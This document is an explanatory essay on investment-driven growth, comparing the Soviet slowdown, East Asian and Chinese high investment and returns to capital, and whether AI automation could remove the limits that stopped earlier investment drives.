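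Even in Allen's account, collectivisation added very little growth. It lowered output in the mid-1930s, then raised it slightly by 1939 because low farm incomes and terror drove peasants into the cities sooner. In the later summary, Allen finds that it reduced consumption per head. The investment drive needed consumption to be a smaller share of output, but Allen's simulations suggest that the drive could have gone almost as fast without collectivisation, which killed more people than any other policy.

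Consumption did eventually grow. Living standards improved substantially after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1970 the average Soviet citizen had about 3,400 calories a day, as much as people in western Europe.

### Growth slows while capital keeps growing

Allen's figures for the whole period are average growth rates in per cent a year, taken from a 1987 study by Gur Ofer. Gross national product (GNP) is nearly the same as GDP.

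| Period | GNP | Capital | Labour | Productivity (TFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Capital grew faster than output in every period. By 1985 the Soviet Union was using more than three times as much capital per unit of output as in 1950.

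An economy in this position has to invest a rising share of its output to keep its capital growing. Suppose 3% of capital wears out each year. If capital is worth two years' output, making it grow by 9% a year takes 24% of output. If it is worth four years' output, making it grow by only 6% a year takes 36%. By Allen's figures, the Soviet investment share rose from 22% in 1950 to 35% in 1989.

### Were machines a poor substitute for workers?

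*Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* (Weitzman, 1970) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the Soviet Union was only about 0.4, so extra machines added little once there were no more spare workers. This would explain the stall without any failure of planning or technology.

The figures in the table imply that Soviet capital per worker quadrupled between 1950 and 1970. Suppose that in 1950 a 1% increase in capital raised output by 0.6%. If the elasticity is 1, the same is true in 1970. If the elasticity is 0.4, a 1% increase in capital raises output by only 0.16% in 1970, so capital growth of 8% a year adds about 1.3 percentage points to annual output growth instead of 4.8.

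Twenty-five years later Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached the same conclusion with more data. They found that the Soviet Union had relied on accumulating capital no more than Japan or South Korea had, but that capital there ran into much sharper diminishing returns. Popov (2006), in *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy*, reproduces their estimates of productivity growth, in per cent a year, for two values of the elasticity:

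| | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960s | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970s | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Both columns use the same figures for output, capital and labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, extra capital should have kept raising output as before, so the shortfall must reflect a collapse in productivity. If it is 0.4, productivity grew steadily, and output fell short because the capital stock became too large for the workforce.

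How wasteful the investment was also depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The golden-rule saving rate, which maximizes long-run consumption, equals capital's share of income, or more generally the percentage by which 1% more capital raises output. If that was about a third, the Soviet investment share of 35% was close to the golden-rule rate. If the elasticity of substitution was 0.4, the investment share was far above that rate, and Soviet citizens could have consumed more by investing less.

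The estimate of 0.4 is fragile. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's equation, which was meant to let the rate of technical progress differ from decade to decade but also made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade. Saul (2017) reports Beare's corrected results in a set of slides on the dispute, *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* With the correction, the elasticity rises from 0.37 to 0.75, and technical progress slows from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.1% in the 1980s. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.75 would reduce the effect of 1% more capital only from 0.6% to about 0.5%.

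Beare did not argue that 0.75 was right either. According to Simon's summary in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, the margins of error were so wide that the data provide almost no information about the elasticity. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. According to Saul, technical progress also slows sharply in that version, a slowdown Easterly and Fischer had denied in their original paper. Saul estimated the elasticity at 0.37 to 0.40 with data from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and at 0.69 after replacing the output and labour figures with those of the Conference Board, a research organisation.

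All these estimates are below 1, which fits the idea that machines could not easily replace Soviet workers. But they don't settle whether diminishing returns or falling productivity caused most of the slowdown.

### Did innovation fail?

The usual explanation among specialists on the Soviet Union was that a planned economy gave people little reason to innovate. In the 1970s, the economist Joseph Berliner described how factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Switching to a new product or process always slowed production for a while, so a manager who innovated risked losing the bonus. Research institutes also worked separately from the factories that were supposed to use their inventions.

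Allen objects that these incentives had existed for decades and did not change around 1970, so they can't explain a sudden drop in productivity growth. The drop is sudden in Allen's table, where productivity growth falls from 1.5% to zero. But it looks gradual in Easterly and Fischer's figures with an elasticity of 1, where growth had already fallen from 2.8% in the 1950s to 0.8% in the 1960s. Poor incentives could also have mattered less while the country was still moving peasants into factories, because that raises output even without new inventions.

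Allen attributes the fall in productivity to the arms race. Military spending rose from 12% of GDP in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s, by CIA estimates, and the military took scientists and engineers from civilian industry. The number of new machine designs that came into use each year fell, mostly in the civilian sector. If productivity growth had stayed at 1.5%, output would have grown by 4% a year in the early 1980s instead of 2%. But the arms race accounts for that whole difference only if it caused all of the decline in productivity growth, and Easterly and Fischer found only a modest effect of defence spending.

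### What the investment bought

Allen's main explanation is that planners invested badly once surplus labour had run out. The share of first-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985. In the 1970s a Gosplan research director reported that 10–12% of new capital stood unused because there was nobody to operate it. The factories lacked labour, which AI might be able to supply.

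A country short of workers can close its old factories and move their staff to better ones, but Soviet planners spent heavily on re-equipping the old ones. The share of investment in iron and steel that went into existing plants rose from 60% in 1970 to 80% over the next decade. Adding capacity at an old steelworks cost 55% more than building on a new site, and it did not free any workers. In the early 1970s, plants in the Russian Republic that received money for reconstruction increased their workforces by 18%. Between 1975 and 1985, the capital stock of the iron and steel industry grew by 55%, while its output grew by 10%.

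Electricity generation, where planners put much more of the money into new plants, did far better. Between 1965 and 1975 its capital grew 2.1 times and its output 2.3 times.

Natural resources took an even larger share. As the mines and oilfields west of the Urals ran down, the government shifted extraction to Siberia, where it cost far more. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28% in 1975 to 39% in 1985. Over the same decade the coal industry's capital grew by 62%, but its output grew by only 4%. Iron miners had to remove 5 tonnes of rock for each tonne of usable ore in 1977 and 8 tonnes in 1982.

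In oil, capital grew 2.4 times and employment by a quarter, while productivity fell by 21%. (Allen also writes that oil output fell by 21%, but the other figures imply that it rose by about a fifth.) Allen calls this a Ricardian trap, after David Ricardo. The Soviet Union could have imported cheap fuel and ore, or used less energy. Instead it tried to be self-sufficient, and most of its factories and homes had no energy meters.

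Against Weitzman, Allen points out that capital and output grew at very different rates in different industries. If machines were poor substitutes for workers, every industry that accumulated capital quickly should have suffered. Japan also invested a similar share of its output and kept growing. Allen considers the elasticity of 0.4 an illusion, because standard estimates assume that firms choose the cheapest way to produce, and Soviet planners did not. His own simulations of the 1930s still use 0.4, so some of their results may change with a higher value.

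Popov argues almost the opposite, that planners replaced too little old equipment. Soviet industry scrapped 2–3% of its capital a year in the 1980s, compared with 4–5% in American manufacturing. Planners avoided replacing production lines because shutting one down put the year's output target at risk. They preferred to build new capacity, even when they had nobody to staff it. Popov concludes that a planned economy can grow well for about thirty years, until the first generation of factories wears out.

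Popov and Allen may be describing the same mistake. According to official statistics, the share of investment that went into reconstruction rose from 33% in 1980 to 50% in 1989, yet factories scrapped little more equipment than before. Much of the money probably bought machines that were installed beside the old ones, while workers stayed on the old machines.

*Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (Kukić, 2024) offers some support for this view. It estimates separately how efficiently the Soviet Union used its workers and its capital. Labour efficiency rose strongly for most of the postwar period and moved closer to the American level. Growth slowed because capital, specifically buildings and other structures, became less efficient. Kukić suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy left the country with many unfinished buildings, which counted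 as capital but produced nothing.

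## What did Japan, Korea, Singapore and China gain from very high investment?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China combined heavy investment with rapid growth for decades. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was investing about a third of its output but growing by only 2% a year, while Singapore invested a larger share and grew several times as fast. In all four Asian countries, households consumed a small share of output, yet they ended up consuming far more than they had at the start. Economists disagree about how much of that gain came from the investment, and whether households could have gained as much while giving up less consumption.

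### What the countries invested

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) rebuilt the growth records of Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong from censuses and national accounts. Singapore's investment share rose from 11% in 1960 to 38% in 1980 and 47% in 1984, then fell substantially before rising again at the end of the decade. Korea's rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to 20% in the mid-1960s, 30% in the early 1980s and nearly 40% in 1991. Taiwan's peaked at 27% in 1975, then stayed around 20%. Hong Kong's hardly changed.

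Growth did not rise consistently with these shares. Between 1966 and 1990, output per person grew by 6.6% a year in Singapore, 6.9% in Korea and 6.8% in Taiwan, so Taiwan matched Singapore while investing little more than half as much. More of Singapore's growth also came from rising employment. The share of its population in work rose from 27% to 51%, mostly because families had fewer children and more women took jobs, while Taiwan's rose only from 28% to 37%. Output per worker therefore grew by only 4.0% a year in Singapore, compared with 5.5% in Taiwan.

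*The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) compares the countries from the year each reached Japan's 1950 income per person. That year was 1961 for Taiwan, 1972 for Korea and 1995 for China. Almost thirty years after those starting points, China, Japan and Taiwan had nearly the same income per person, and Korea was somewhat ahead. China invested the most. *The Return to Capital in China* (Bai, Hsieh and Qian, 2006) puts its investment share at 30% in 1978 and 42% in 2005. Japan's peaked at roughly 35% in the early 1970s.

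### What was left to consume

If a country's exports and imports roughly balance, households and government consume whatever it doesn't invest, which allows a rough estimate of how fast consumption grew. If Singapore was still investing only 11% of its output in 1966, the share left for consumption fell from 89% that year to about 60% in 1990. Output per person grew almost fivefold over the same period, so consumption per person still more than tripled, growing about 5% a year. Singapore was probably investing more than 11% in 1966, so this estimate overstates how much the consumption share fell. The same calculation for Korea gives nearly a fourfold increase in consumption per person, or between 5% and 6% a year.

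Households got somewhat less than these amounts, which include government services. Singapore also came to save more than it invested and sent the difference abroad.

In China, household consumption fell from roughly half of GDP around 1980 to little more than a third around 2010, and has since recovered to about 40%. Output per person grew by 7.7% a year from 1978 to 2023, according to the national accounts figures that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use. Household consumption per person must therefore have grown by about 7.2% a year, or more than twentyfold over the 45 years. The falling share lowered consumption growth by about half a percentage point a year. Few populations have ever gained so much so quickly, although households couldn't have known this at the start.

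### How governments held consumption down

Singapore held down consumption most openly. Since 1955 its government has run a compulsory savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund. *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?* (Kasa 1997, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco) reports that employees at the time had to pay in 21.5% of their wages and employers another 18.5%. A worker earning 1,000 dollars therefore cost the firm 1,185 dollars, of which 400 went into the fund. The money still belonged to the workers, so the scheme postponed their consumption more than it reduced it. Foreign companies also paid for about a quarter of Singapore's fixed investment in the 1980s, and for over 60% of investment in manufacturing, so Singaporeans had to give up less consumption.

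The Korean state used banks and wages to support investment. From the early 1960s it controlled the main banks, kept interest rates low and directed loans to exporters, and in the 1970s to steelworks, shipyards and chemical plants. Depositors often earned less than inflation, so savers in effect subsidised the firms that received the loans. The state also restricted trade unions until the country began to democratise in 1987, and wages lagged for years. By Young's figures, labour's share of income in Korean manufacturing dipped from 50% in the late 1960s to 48% in the early 1970s, then reached 57% by the late 1980s.

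China capped interest on bank deposits until 2015. A low rate makes saving less rewarding, but it can still lead a family to save more if they are saving for a fixed goal. Someone who wants 100,000 yuan in twenty years, after inflation, has to save about 3,400 yuan a year if deposits pay 4% above inflation, and 5,000 if they only match inflation. Chinese families had many such goals because, when state firms closed or shed staff in the 1990s, workers lost much of the housing, health care and pensions that the firms had provided.

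Household thrift explains only about half of China's high saving. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, report that households received 62% of GDP in 2016. They saved 31% of that income according to household surveys, or 36% according to the national accounts. So they saved 19% to 22% of GDP and consumed about 40% to 43%. Firms and government received the other 38% and, by the paper's corrected figures, saved about half of it. If Chinese households had saved only 10% of their income, they would have consumed 56% of GDP, still far below the American 68%. To reach the American level, they would also need to receive a larger share of GDP.

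### Did the growth come from inputs or productivity?

Young investigated whether East Asian economies had become unusually good at using their workers and machines or had just added many more of both. He counted hours of work, weighted by the pay of workers of each age, sex and education level, and estimated the stock of five types of capital from past investment. He then subtracted the contributions of labor and capital from output growth to get TFP growth.

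The table shows the result for 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong), in percentage points of growth a year. Each input's contribution is Young's growth rate for that input multiplied by its share of income. The figures for Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

| | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Productivity (TFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
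| South Korea | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Young concluded that output in these economies grew at an almost unprecedented rate, but that their productivity growth was in the normal range for rich countries and Latin America, except in Singapore, where it was lower. Singapore's government, which supplied much of the unpublished data, disagreed with all of his conclusions.

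In the same year, Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* used these findings to compare Singapore with the Soviet Union. He argued that both had grown by mobilising resources and that neither could repeat this. Singapore had almost doubled the employed share of its population. More than half of its workers had once had no schooling, but two thirds of the later workforce had finished secondary school. Investment had risen from 11% of output to over 40%. He thought that an investment share of 70% "would be ridiculous", so growth had to slow.

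In the growth accounts Allen uses, Soviet productivity rose by about 1.5% a year until 1970, faster than Singapore's. Productivity growth alone therefore does not explain why Singaporeans did better than Soviet citizens. One plausible reason is that Singapore's factories sold much of their output abroad, where buyers could refuse it, while Soviet plants only had to meet their targets.

### Hsieh's reply

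Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, approached the problem from the income side. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, as wages or as payments to the owners of capital. If output grows faster than the inputs do, then wages or returns to capital must be rising. So productivity growth can also be calculated from prices:

TFP growth = capital's share of income × growth in the return to capital + labour's share × growth in real wages

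Here the return means what a unit of capital earns before wear is deducted. With perfect data, this method and Young's would give identical answers. In Young's figures for Singapore, capital grew 3.0 points a year faster than output, while capital's share of income stayed at about 53%. Each unit of capital must therefore have earned about 3% less every year, and by 1990 half as much as in 1966. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for education and hours, rose by 2.8% a year. Weighting these two rates by the income shares of capital and labour gives 0.53 × (−3.0) + 0.47 × 2.8, or −0.3% a year, which is Young's result.

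Hsieh found no such fall. What capital earned in Singapore's markets had stayed roughly constant, despite all the investment in the national accounts. Replacing −3.0 with zero in the sum turns productivity growth from −0.3% into 1.3% a year, and Hsieh's own estimates are somewhat higher. Fernald and Neiman (2011) set both sides out for roughly 1970 to 1990, in per cent a year:

| | Young, from quantities | Hsieh, from prices |
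|---|---|---|
| Singapore | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Taiwan | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Hong Kong | 2.3 | 2.3 |

They explain the gap in Singapore by arguing that Hsieh and Young measured different things. Singapore offered some firms, many of them foreign, tax breaks and cheap capital. Hsieh's market data showed the cost of capital for other firms and missed the growing subsidies to the favoured ones. Young counted all income other than wages, including monopoly profits, as the return to capital. Those profits were shrinking relative to the capital stock, so the return he inferred fell even where the cost of capital did not.

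After correcting for both problems, Fernald and Neiman find that technology in Singapore got slightly worse over the two decades, much as Young had said. Output grew by nearly 10% a year at the favoured firms, even though their technology got worse, and by about 6% a year at the other firms, whose technology improved. This fits poorly with the idea that foreign investment brings better methods, since most foreign investment went to the favoured firms.

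The data still leave some doubt. Young warned that Singapore's index tracked sales in current prices for at least 40% of manufacturing output. Electronics prices were surely falling, so real output in that industry probably grew faster than the index. The disagreement between Young and Hsieh matters less for the four economies together. Productivity accounts for about a sixth of their average growth by Young's method and a little over a quarter by Hsieh's, so most of the growth came from additional capital and labour by both methods.

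Singapore's trade ministry, MTI (2010), later applied Hsieh's method to 1997 to 2009 and again found higher productivity growth than the usual method does. Nearly all the improvement was in the return to capital, while real wages grew slowly.

### Did Singapore invest too much?

An economy can invest beyond the golden rule, the point past which more investment permanently lowers consumption. Kasa tested for this by comparing total capital income with total investment. If capital income is consistently higher, the economy is not over-investing. In the United States between 1975 and 1985, capital income was about 27% of output and investment was about 16%. Japan also passed the test, despite its much higher investment.

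Singapore's capital did not clearly earn more than the country invested. Over the twenty years to the mid-1990s, investment averaged about 37% of output, while capital earned about 35.5%. In the early 1980s investment consistently exceeded capital's income. Kasa concluded only that he could not rule out over-investment, since the capital might still pay off later. He also had to estimate capital's income statistically because Singapore did not publish it. Still, an economy that invests even slightly more than its capital earns gets nothing extra to consume from owning that capital. Taiwan's record is similar.

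### China's return to capital before 2008

Bai and colleagues asked whether China was investing too much by estimating what its capital earned. If prices of machines and buildings rise in line with other prices, the calculation is short:

return = capital's share of income ÷ (capital ÷ yearly output) − depreciation

With a capital share of 50%, capital worth 1.67 years' output and depreciation of 10% a year, the return is 20%. Their estimates for individual years also allow for changes in the relative price of capital goods:

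| | Capital, in years of output | Capital's share of income | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1.39 | 50% | 23% |
| 1993 | 1.31 | 50% | 28% |
| 2001 | 1.65 | 49% | 18% |
| 2005 | 1.72 | 59% | 21% |

Bai and colleagues found that the return on capital in China fell from about 25% to about 20% during the 1990s and then stayed near that level, although investment rose by 8 percentage points of GDP. The return was higher than in most of the 52 economies in their comparison, and they saw no evidence that China as a whole was investing too much.

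The level of the return is less certain than its trend. Taxes on output and profits lower it by about 10 percentage points. If firms charged 10% more than their costs, part of capital's income would be monopoly profit, and a measured return of 20% would be about 14%. The recovery after 2001 depends on a jump in capital's share of income, and part of that jump occurred because statisticians stopped counting all the earnings of the self-employed as wages. If the share had stayed at its 2003 level of 50%, the return in 2005 would have been about 16%.

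### Less output from each unit of investment

China responded to the 2008 financial crisis with a large stimulus, and local governments borrowed much of the money through companies set up for the purpose. Investment rose, but the return to capital dropped sharply after 2008 and ended up well below what Japan, Korea and Taiwan had earned at similar incomes, according to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, who use the updated estimates of Chen and colleagues. Sun, Yang and Xiao had expected returns to fall eventually, as in Japan and the United States, but only once China had accumulated much more capital.

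In *China's Economic Ascendancy?*, the economist Stephen Roach finds that China's capital stock doubled relative to output between 2002 and 2019. He blames a shift from private firms back to less efficient state-owned ones. If the ratio in the formula above doubled from 1.67 to 3.34 and nothing else changed, the return would fall from 20% to 5%. That is only a rough guide, since Roach may not measure capital the same way.

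A simpler measure divides the growth rate by the investment share. For an economy that invests 40% of its output and grows by 10%, the result is 25%, or 25 cents of extra yearly output for each dollar invested. *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?*, an opinion article in Yicai Global, puts China's figure at 25% in the early 2000s and 14% more recently, and says 14% is still higher than in other countries.

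That reassurance depends on the official growth rate. With growth of 5.0% and an investment share of 40.5%, China now gets about 12 cents of extra output per dollar invested, against 10 cents in the United States. If Rhodium Group is right that the economy grew by only 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025, China gets 6 or 7 cents, though a lower true investment share would raise that figure. The measure is also crude, because it counts growth from better technology or more workers as a return on investment, and it falls when a shrinking workforce slows growth.

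China's returns would have fallen after 2008 even without waste, because an economy that grows more slowly needs less new capital. Suppose a country invests 42% of its output and a tenth of its capital wears out each year. If it grows by 10% a year, its capital stock settles at 2.1 years of output. If growth drops to 5%, the stock settles at 2.8 years. With half of income going to capital, the return after depreciation falls from about 14% to about 8%. To keep the return at 14%, the country would have to cut its investment share to about 32%, but China's official share stayed above 40%.

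### Property

Much of the additional investment went into housing and infrastructure. Chinese local governments earn money by selling the right to use land, and they borrowed against future sales to build roads, railways and industrial parks. Deposits earned little interest and families had few other good places to put their savings, so they bought flats, often more than one. Rising property prices benefited both local governments and families, and construction continued.

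A flat that costs 1 million yuan to build adds that much to GDP during construction, whether or not anybody moves in. After that it adds only the value of the housing it provides each year, and an empty flat provides none. A construction boom can therefore keep growth high for years while doing little to raise later output. After China limited developers' borrowing in 2020, large firms such as Evergrande defaulted. The slump that followed also hurt consumption, because families that had saved in property were now poorer.

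Housing explains only part of the gap. Infrastructure has taken 7% to 10% of output since the early 2000s, which is high for a middle-income country but has not risen rapidly. Some of the low-return investment was in ordinary business. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also cite research that finds lower returns on research and development in China than in Taiwan.

### Over-investment, or the end of catch-up?

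Michael Pettis, who teaches finance at Peking University, is the best-known critic of China's investment. He argues that "a large and rising share of economic activity" in China is investment that does not pay for itself, and that the country has to shift towards consumption by moving income from governments and firms to households. An article in Yicai Global criticizes him for not estimating how large the problem is.

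It is hard for a country to make a shift like that while growing quickly. Suppose China wanted to raise household consumption from 40% to 50% of GDP over ten years and lower investment from 40% to 30%, while its economy grew by 4% a year. Consumption would have to grow by more than 6% a year, and investment by only 1%. If consumption grew by 4% instead, the economy could keep growing by 4% only by keeping investment high or selling more abroad.

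Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues offer a rival account in which China's record is mostly ordinary. Their model, like Korinek and Suh's, has a single household that chooses how much to invest. It leaves out deposit caps, property developers and local governments, but includes China's measured productivity relative to the United States, which rose gradually as the country caught up. A standard model of a country as poor as China was in 1978 predicts returns to capital of about 500% and a burst of investment that never happened. Adding gradual catch-up brings both close to their actual levels until 2008, and the model fits income per person well up to 2023. The same model works reasonably well for Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

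If that is right, China's high investment before 2008 may not have required much suppression. Given the returns, a household free to choose would have saved about as much. But this result depends on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. With a less willing household, the model gives lower investment than China actually had.

One estimate attributes about 80% of China's growth in output per person since 1978 to productivity, which seems to contradict the finding that East Asia grew by adding inputs. Most of the contradiction comes from a difference in accounting. When productivity rises, people add machines to keep capital in proportion to output. This estimate counts the growth from those machines as productivity, while Young's method counts it as capital. Applied to the same Chinese figures, Young's method attributes about 58% of the growth to capital and about 40% to productivity.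 For Singapore, though, productivity contributes nothing by either method.

The model fits China's record less well after 2008, and its errors support Pettis's view. It predicts much less investment than China reported. With investment set at 44% of output every year, it predicts faster growth than China achieved. So the additional investment added little to growth, or some of it never happened. The authors think both are true.

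The model can't really settle the dispute, because it takes productivity as given. If a city builds an airport that nobody uses, the capital stock grows but output doesn't, and statisticians record weaker productivity growth. The model treats that weakness as the end of catch-up and predicts slower growth, while Pettis would call the same airport over-investment. To tell over-investment from the end of catch-up, one would have to check whether a well-run country at China's income would have built each project. The model's close match to China's income is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the base year for the productivity series was chosen to give the best fit.

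Both accounts predict that China will slow down. Productivity relative to the United States stopped rising at about 55% of the American level in Japan, just below two thirds in Korea and 81% in Taiwan. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assume that China, now at 44%, will stop at 45%, which is lower than any of those three. Their forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. If China stops at 45%, American output would grow faster than Chinese output by 2034. If China reached 70%, that would not happen until 2055, and Chinese income per person in 2100 would be 72% of the American level instead of 38%.

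### Is Chinese consumption undercounted?

Some of the gap between China and other countries may be statistical error. Local officials reported inflated output and investment, partly because growth helped their careers. After corruption cases, Liaoning cut its reported GDP by about 22% and Inner Mongolia by about 11%. Chen and colleagues corrected the national figures with value-added tax records, which are harder to fake because officials would have to hand over tax on any output they invented.

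They estimate that China overstated its growth by 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016, and that investment fell from 43.9% of GDP in 2010 to 35.6% in 2016, when the official figure was 42.7%. A press report on the findings, *China's economy might be nearly a seventh smaller than reported*, adds that local and national figures for consumption agree closely, so the exaggeration is mostly in industry and investment. If consumption was reported correctly and GDP was about 11% too high, as the corrected saving rate implies, households consumed about 45% of output in 2016 instead of the reported 40%.

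China's statistics also understate housing consumption. When a family lives in its own flat, statisticians count the rent it would have paid as consumption. Bai and colleagues note that China set this rent at 3% of the housing's original cost. For a flat that cost 200,000 yuan and is now worth 1 million, that is 6,000 yuan a year, while 3% of its present value would be 30,000. Correcting this would raise both consumption and GDP, and with them consumption's share of GDP. But even if the missing rent came to another 5% of GDP, households would still have consumed less than half of output in 2016, compared with about 55% in the world as a whole.

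### How long it lasted, and whether households were repaid

| | Highest investment share | Time near or above 35% | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 35%, early 1970s | a few years | the oil shock of 1973 and slower catch-up |
| South Korea | nearly 40%, 1991 | about 1990 to 1997 | the Asian financial crisis |
| Singapore | 47%, 1984 | average of 37% over about 20 years | a recession in 1985, then the Asian financial crisis |
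| China | about 45%, 2010 | about 20 years, officially above 40% | not clearly over: 40.5% in 2024 |
| Taiwan | 27%, 1975 | never | |

China has kept its investment share high for longer than any other large economy. On the corrected figures, it was above 40% for perhaps ten years. None of these economies stayed above 50%, while explosive growth in the AK model would require 80%. However, their capital also had a lower return than the machines in that model.

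Households mostly got back the consumption they had given up, and fairly quickly. In Korea, workers' share of manufacturing income rose, so they gained more than they would have from output growth alone. Japan's income per person kept rising relative to America's until the 1990s, long after investment had peaked. Singaporeans consumed several times as much as their parents had, but the comparison with Taiwan suggests they could have done so while saving less. Singapore's wages also grew slowly after 1997, so much of the later gain went to owners of capital.

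Chinese households' gains depended on when they saved. Those who saved through the 1980s and 1990s earned little on their deposits, but their wages rose with the economy, in which capital was earning 20% or more. Those who put their savings into flats in 2020 helped to finance some of the least productive investment of the whole period, and have so far lost money on the flats.

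## Would AI remove the limits that stopped earlier investment drives?

Earlier investment drives slowed when countries ran short of spare workers, caught up with foreign technology or put their money into projects that earned little. AI could in principle supply both workers and new technology. It is less clear that it would help people choose better projects, and power stations would still take time to build. Unlike Soviet steelworks, chips also lose most of their value within a few years, which is a problem for an economy that invests mainly in them.

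### Workers

An economy can build AI workers only for the jobs that AI can do. Latham-Proença, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated how much growth it would get from automating only part of its work. He starts from two growth rates: 2% a year with today's automation, and the 18% that Korinek and Suh's model gives for full automation. He adds 5 points for depreciation to each, which gives 7% and 23% before wear. He then assumes that automating each further tenth of the work people do now multiplies this gross rate by the same factor, about 1.13:

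g + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1 − f) × (g₁ + δ)^f

Here f is the share of today's human work that machines take over, g₀ is the growth rate if they take over none of it, and g₁ is the growth rate if they take over all of it. The 50% and 75% figures are his, and the 25% and 90% figures come from the same formula.

| Share of today's human work automated | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.4% |
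| 50% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 18.0% |

Automating the last quarter of the work adds more growth than automating the first half. But the shape of this curve is an assumption, which Latham-Proença chose because it is simple and needs no further data. He also warns that the growth rates for partial automation might not last, since returns to capital still diminish as long as people do some necessary tasks. Suppose machines do 40% of all tasks today and automation stops once they also do 75% of the rest, or 85% in total. If the investment share stays constant and workers' productivity rises by 2% a year, growth of the capital stock slows gradually, as Solow described, from 12.1% to about 10% after ten years and 8.4% after twenty.

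Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sees the last few tasks as less of an obstacle. If people still have to do one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. An economy that doubles every year would take a little over four years to grow that much. By the same reasoning, an economy that still needs people for a quarter of its tasks can grow only fourfold. Binder's argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. If those jobs are wiring substations and maintaining chip plants, a former accountant would need years of training.

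The remaining jobs may well be physical ones. Tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and grasping, are often hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computing power grows by about 22% a year, and machines take over a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92.

Those dates mean very little. The example puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10²² operations a year, but by the figures in Binder's longer series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one current eight-chip server can do about 95 times as many. The long gap between the two tasks also comes from an assumption, that the physical one needs ten million times as much computation.

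Binder expects a short gap between automating remote work and automating physical work. He argues that AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and that hardware is no longer the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when controlled well. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

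Humanoid robots cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars because manufacturers make so few of them, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A robot that cost $200,000 and worked at half a person's pace would pay for itself in about a year and a half, which would still be an excellent investment if it could do the job reliably. Binder himself calls today's AI agents clumsy and not close to doing all human work.

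### New technology

A country that has caught up with the leaders has to invent its own technology, and that is getting harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth in output per person constant. A country can't keep doubling its number of human scientists, but it might be able to keep doubling its number of AI researchers.

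Whether that makes growth speed up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems double their own capability in one year. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth takes more than five years and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 20% less time, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, which economists call a singularity. No real process can reach infinity, so in practice growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

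*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to an economy with several kinds of research. For example, better software helps researchers design better chips, and better chips help them write better software. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computers. If the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

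The condition depends on labour's share of income today, how quickly returns to research diminish, and what share of tasks machines take over in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues report that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would meet the condition. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

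Latham-Proença's formula gives growth of only 3.2% a year when 13% of human work is automated. The two results differ so much because his formula leaves out the research feedback, and because the 13% threshold assumes that no remaining human task ever holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. If tasks hold each other back, each additional AI worker contributes less than the one before, and growth gradually slows unless machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough.

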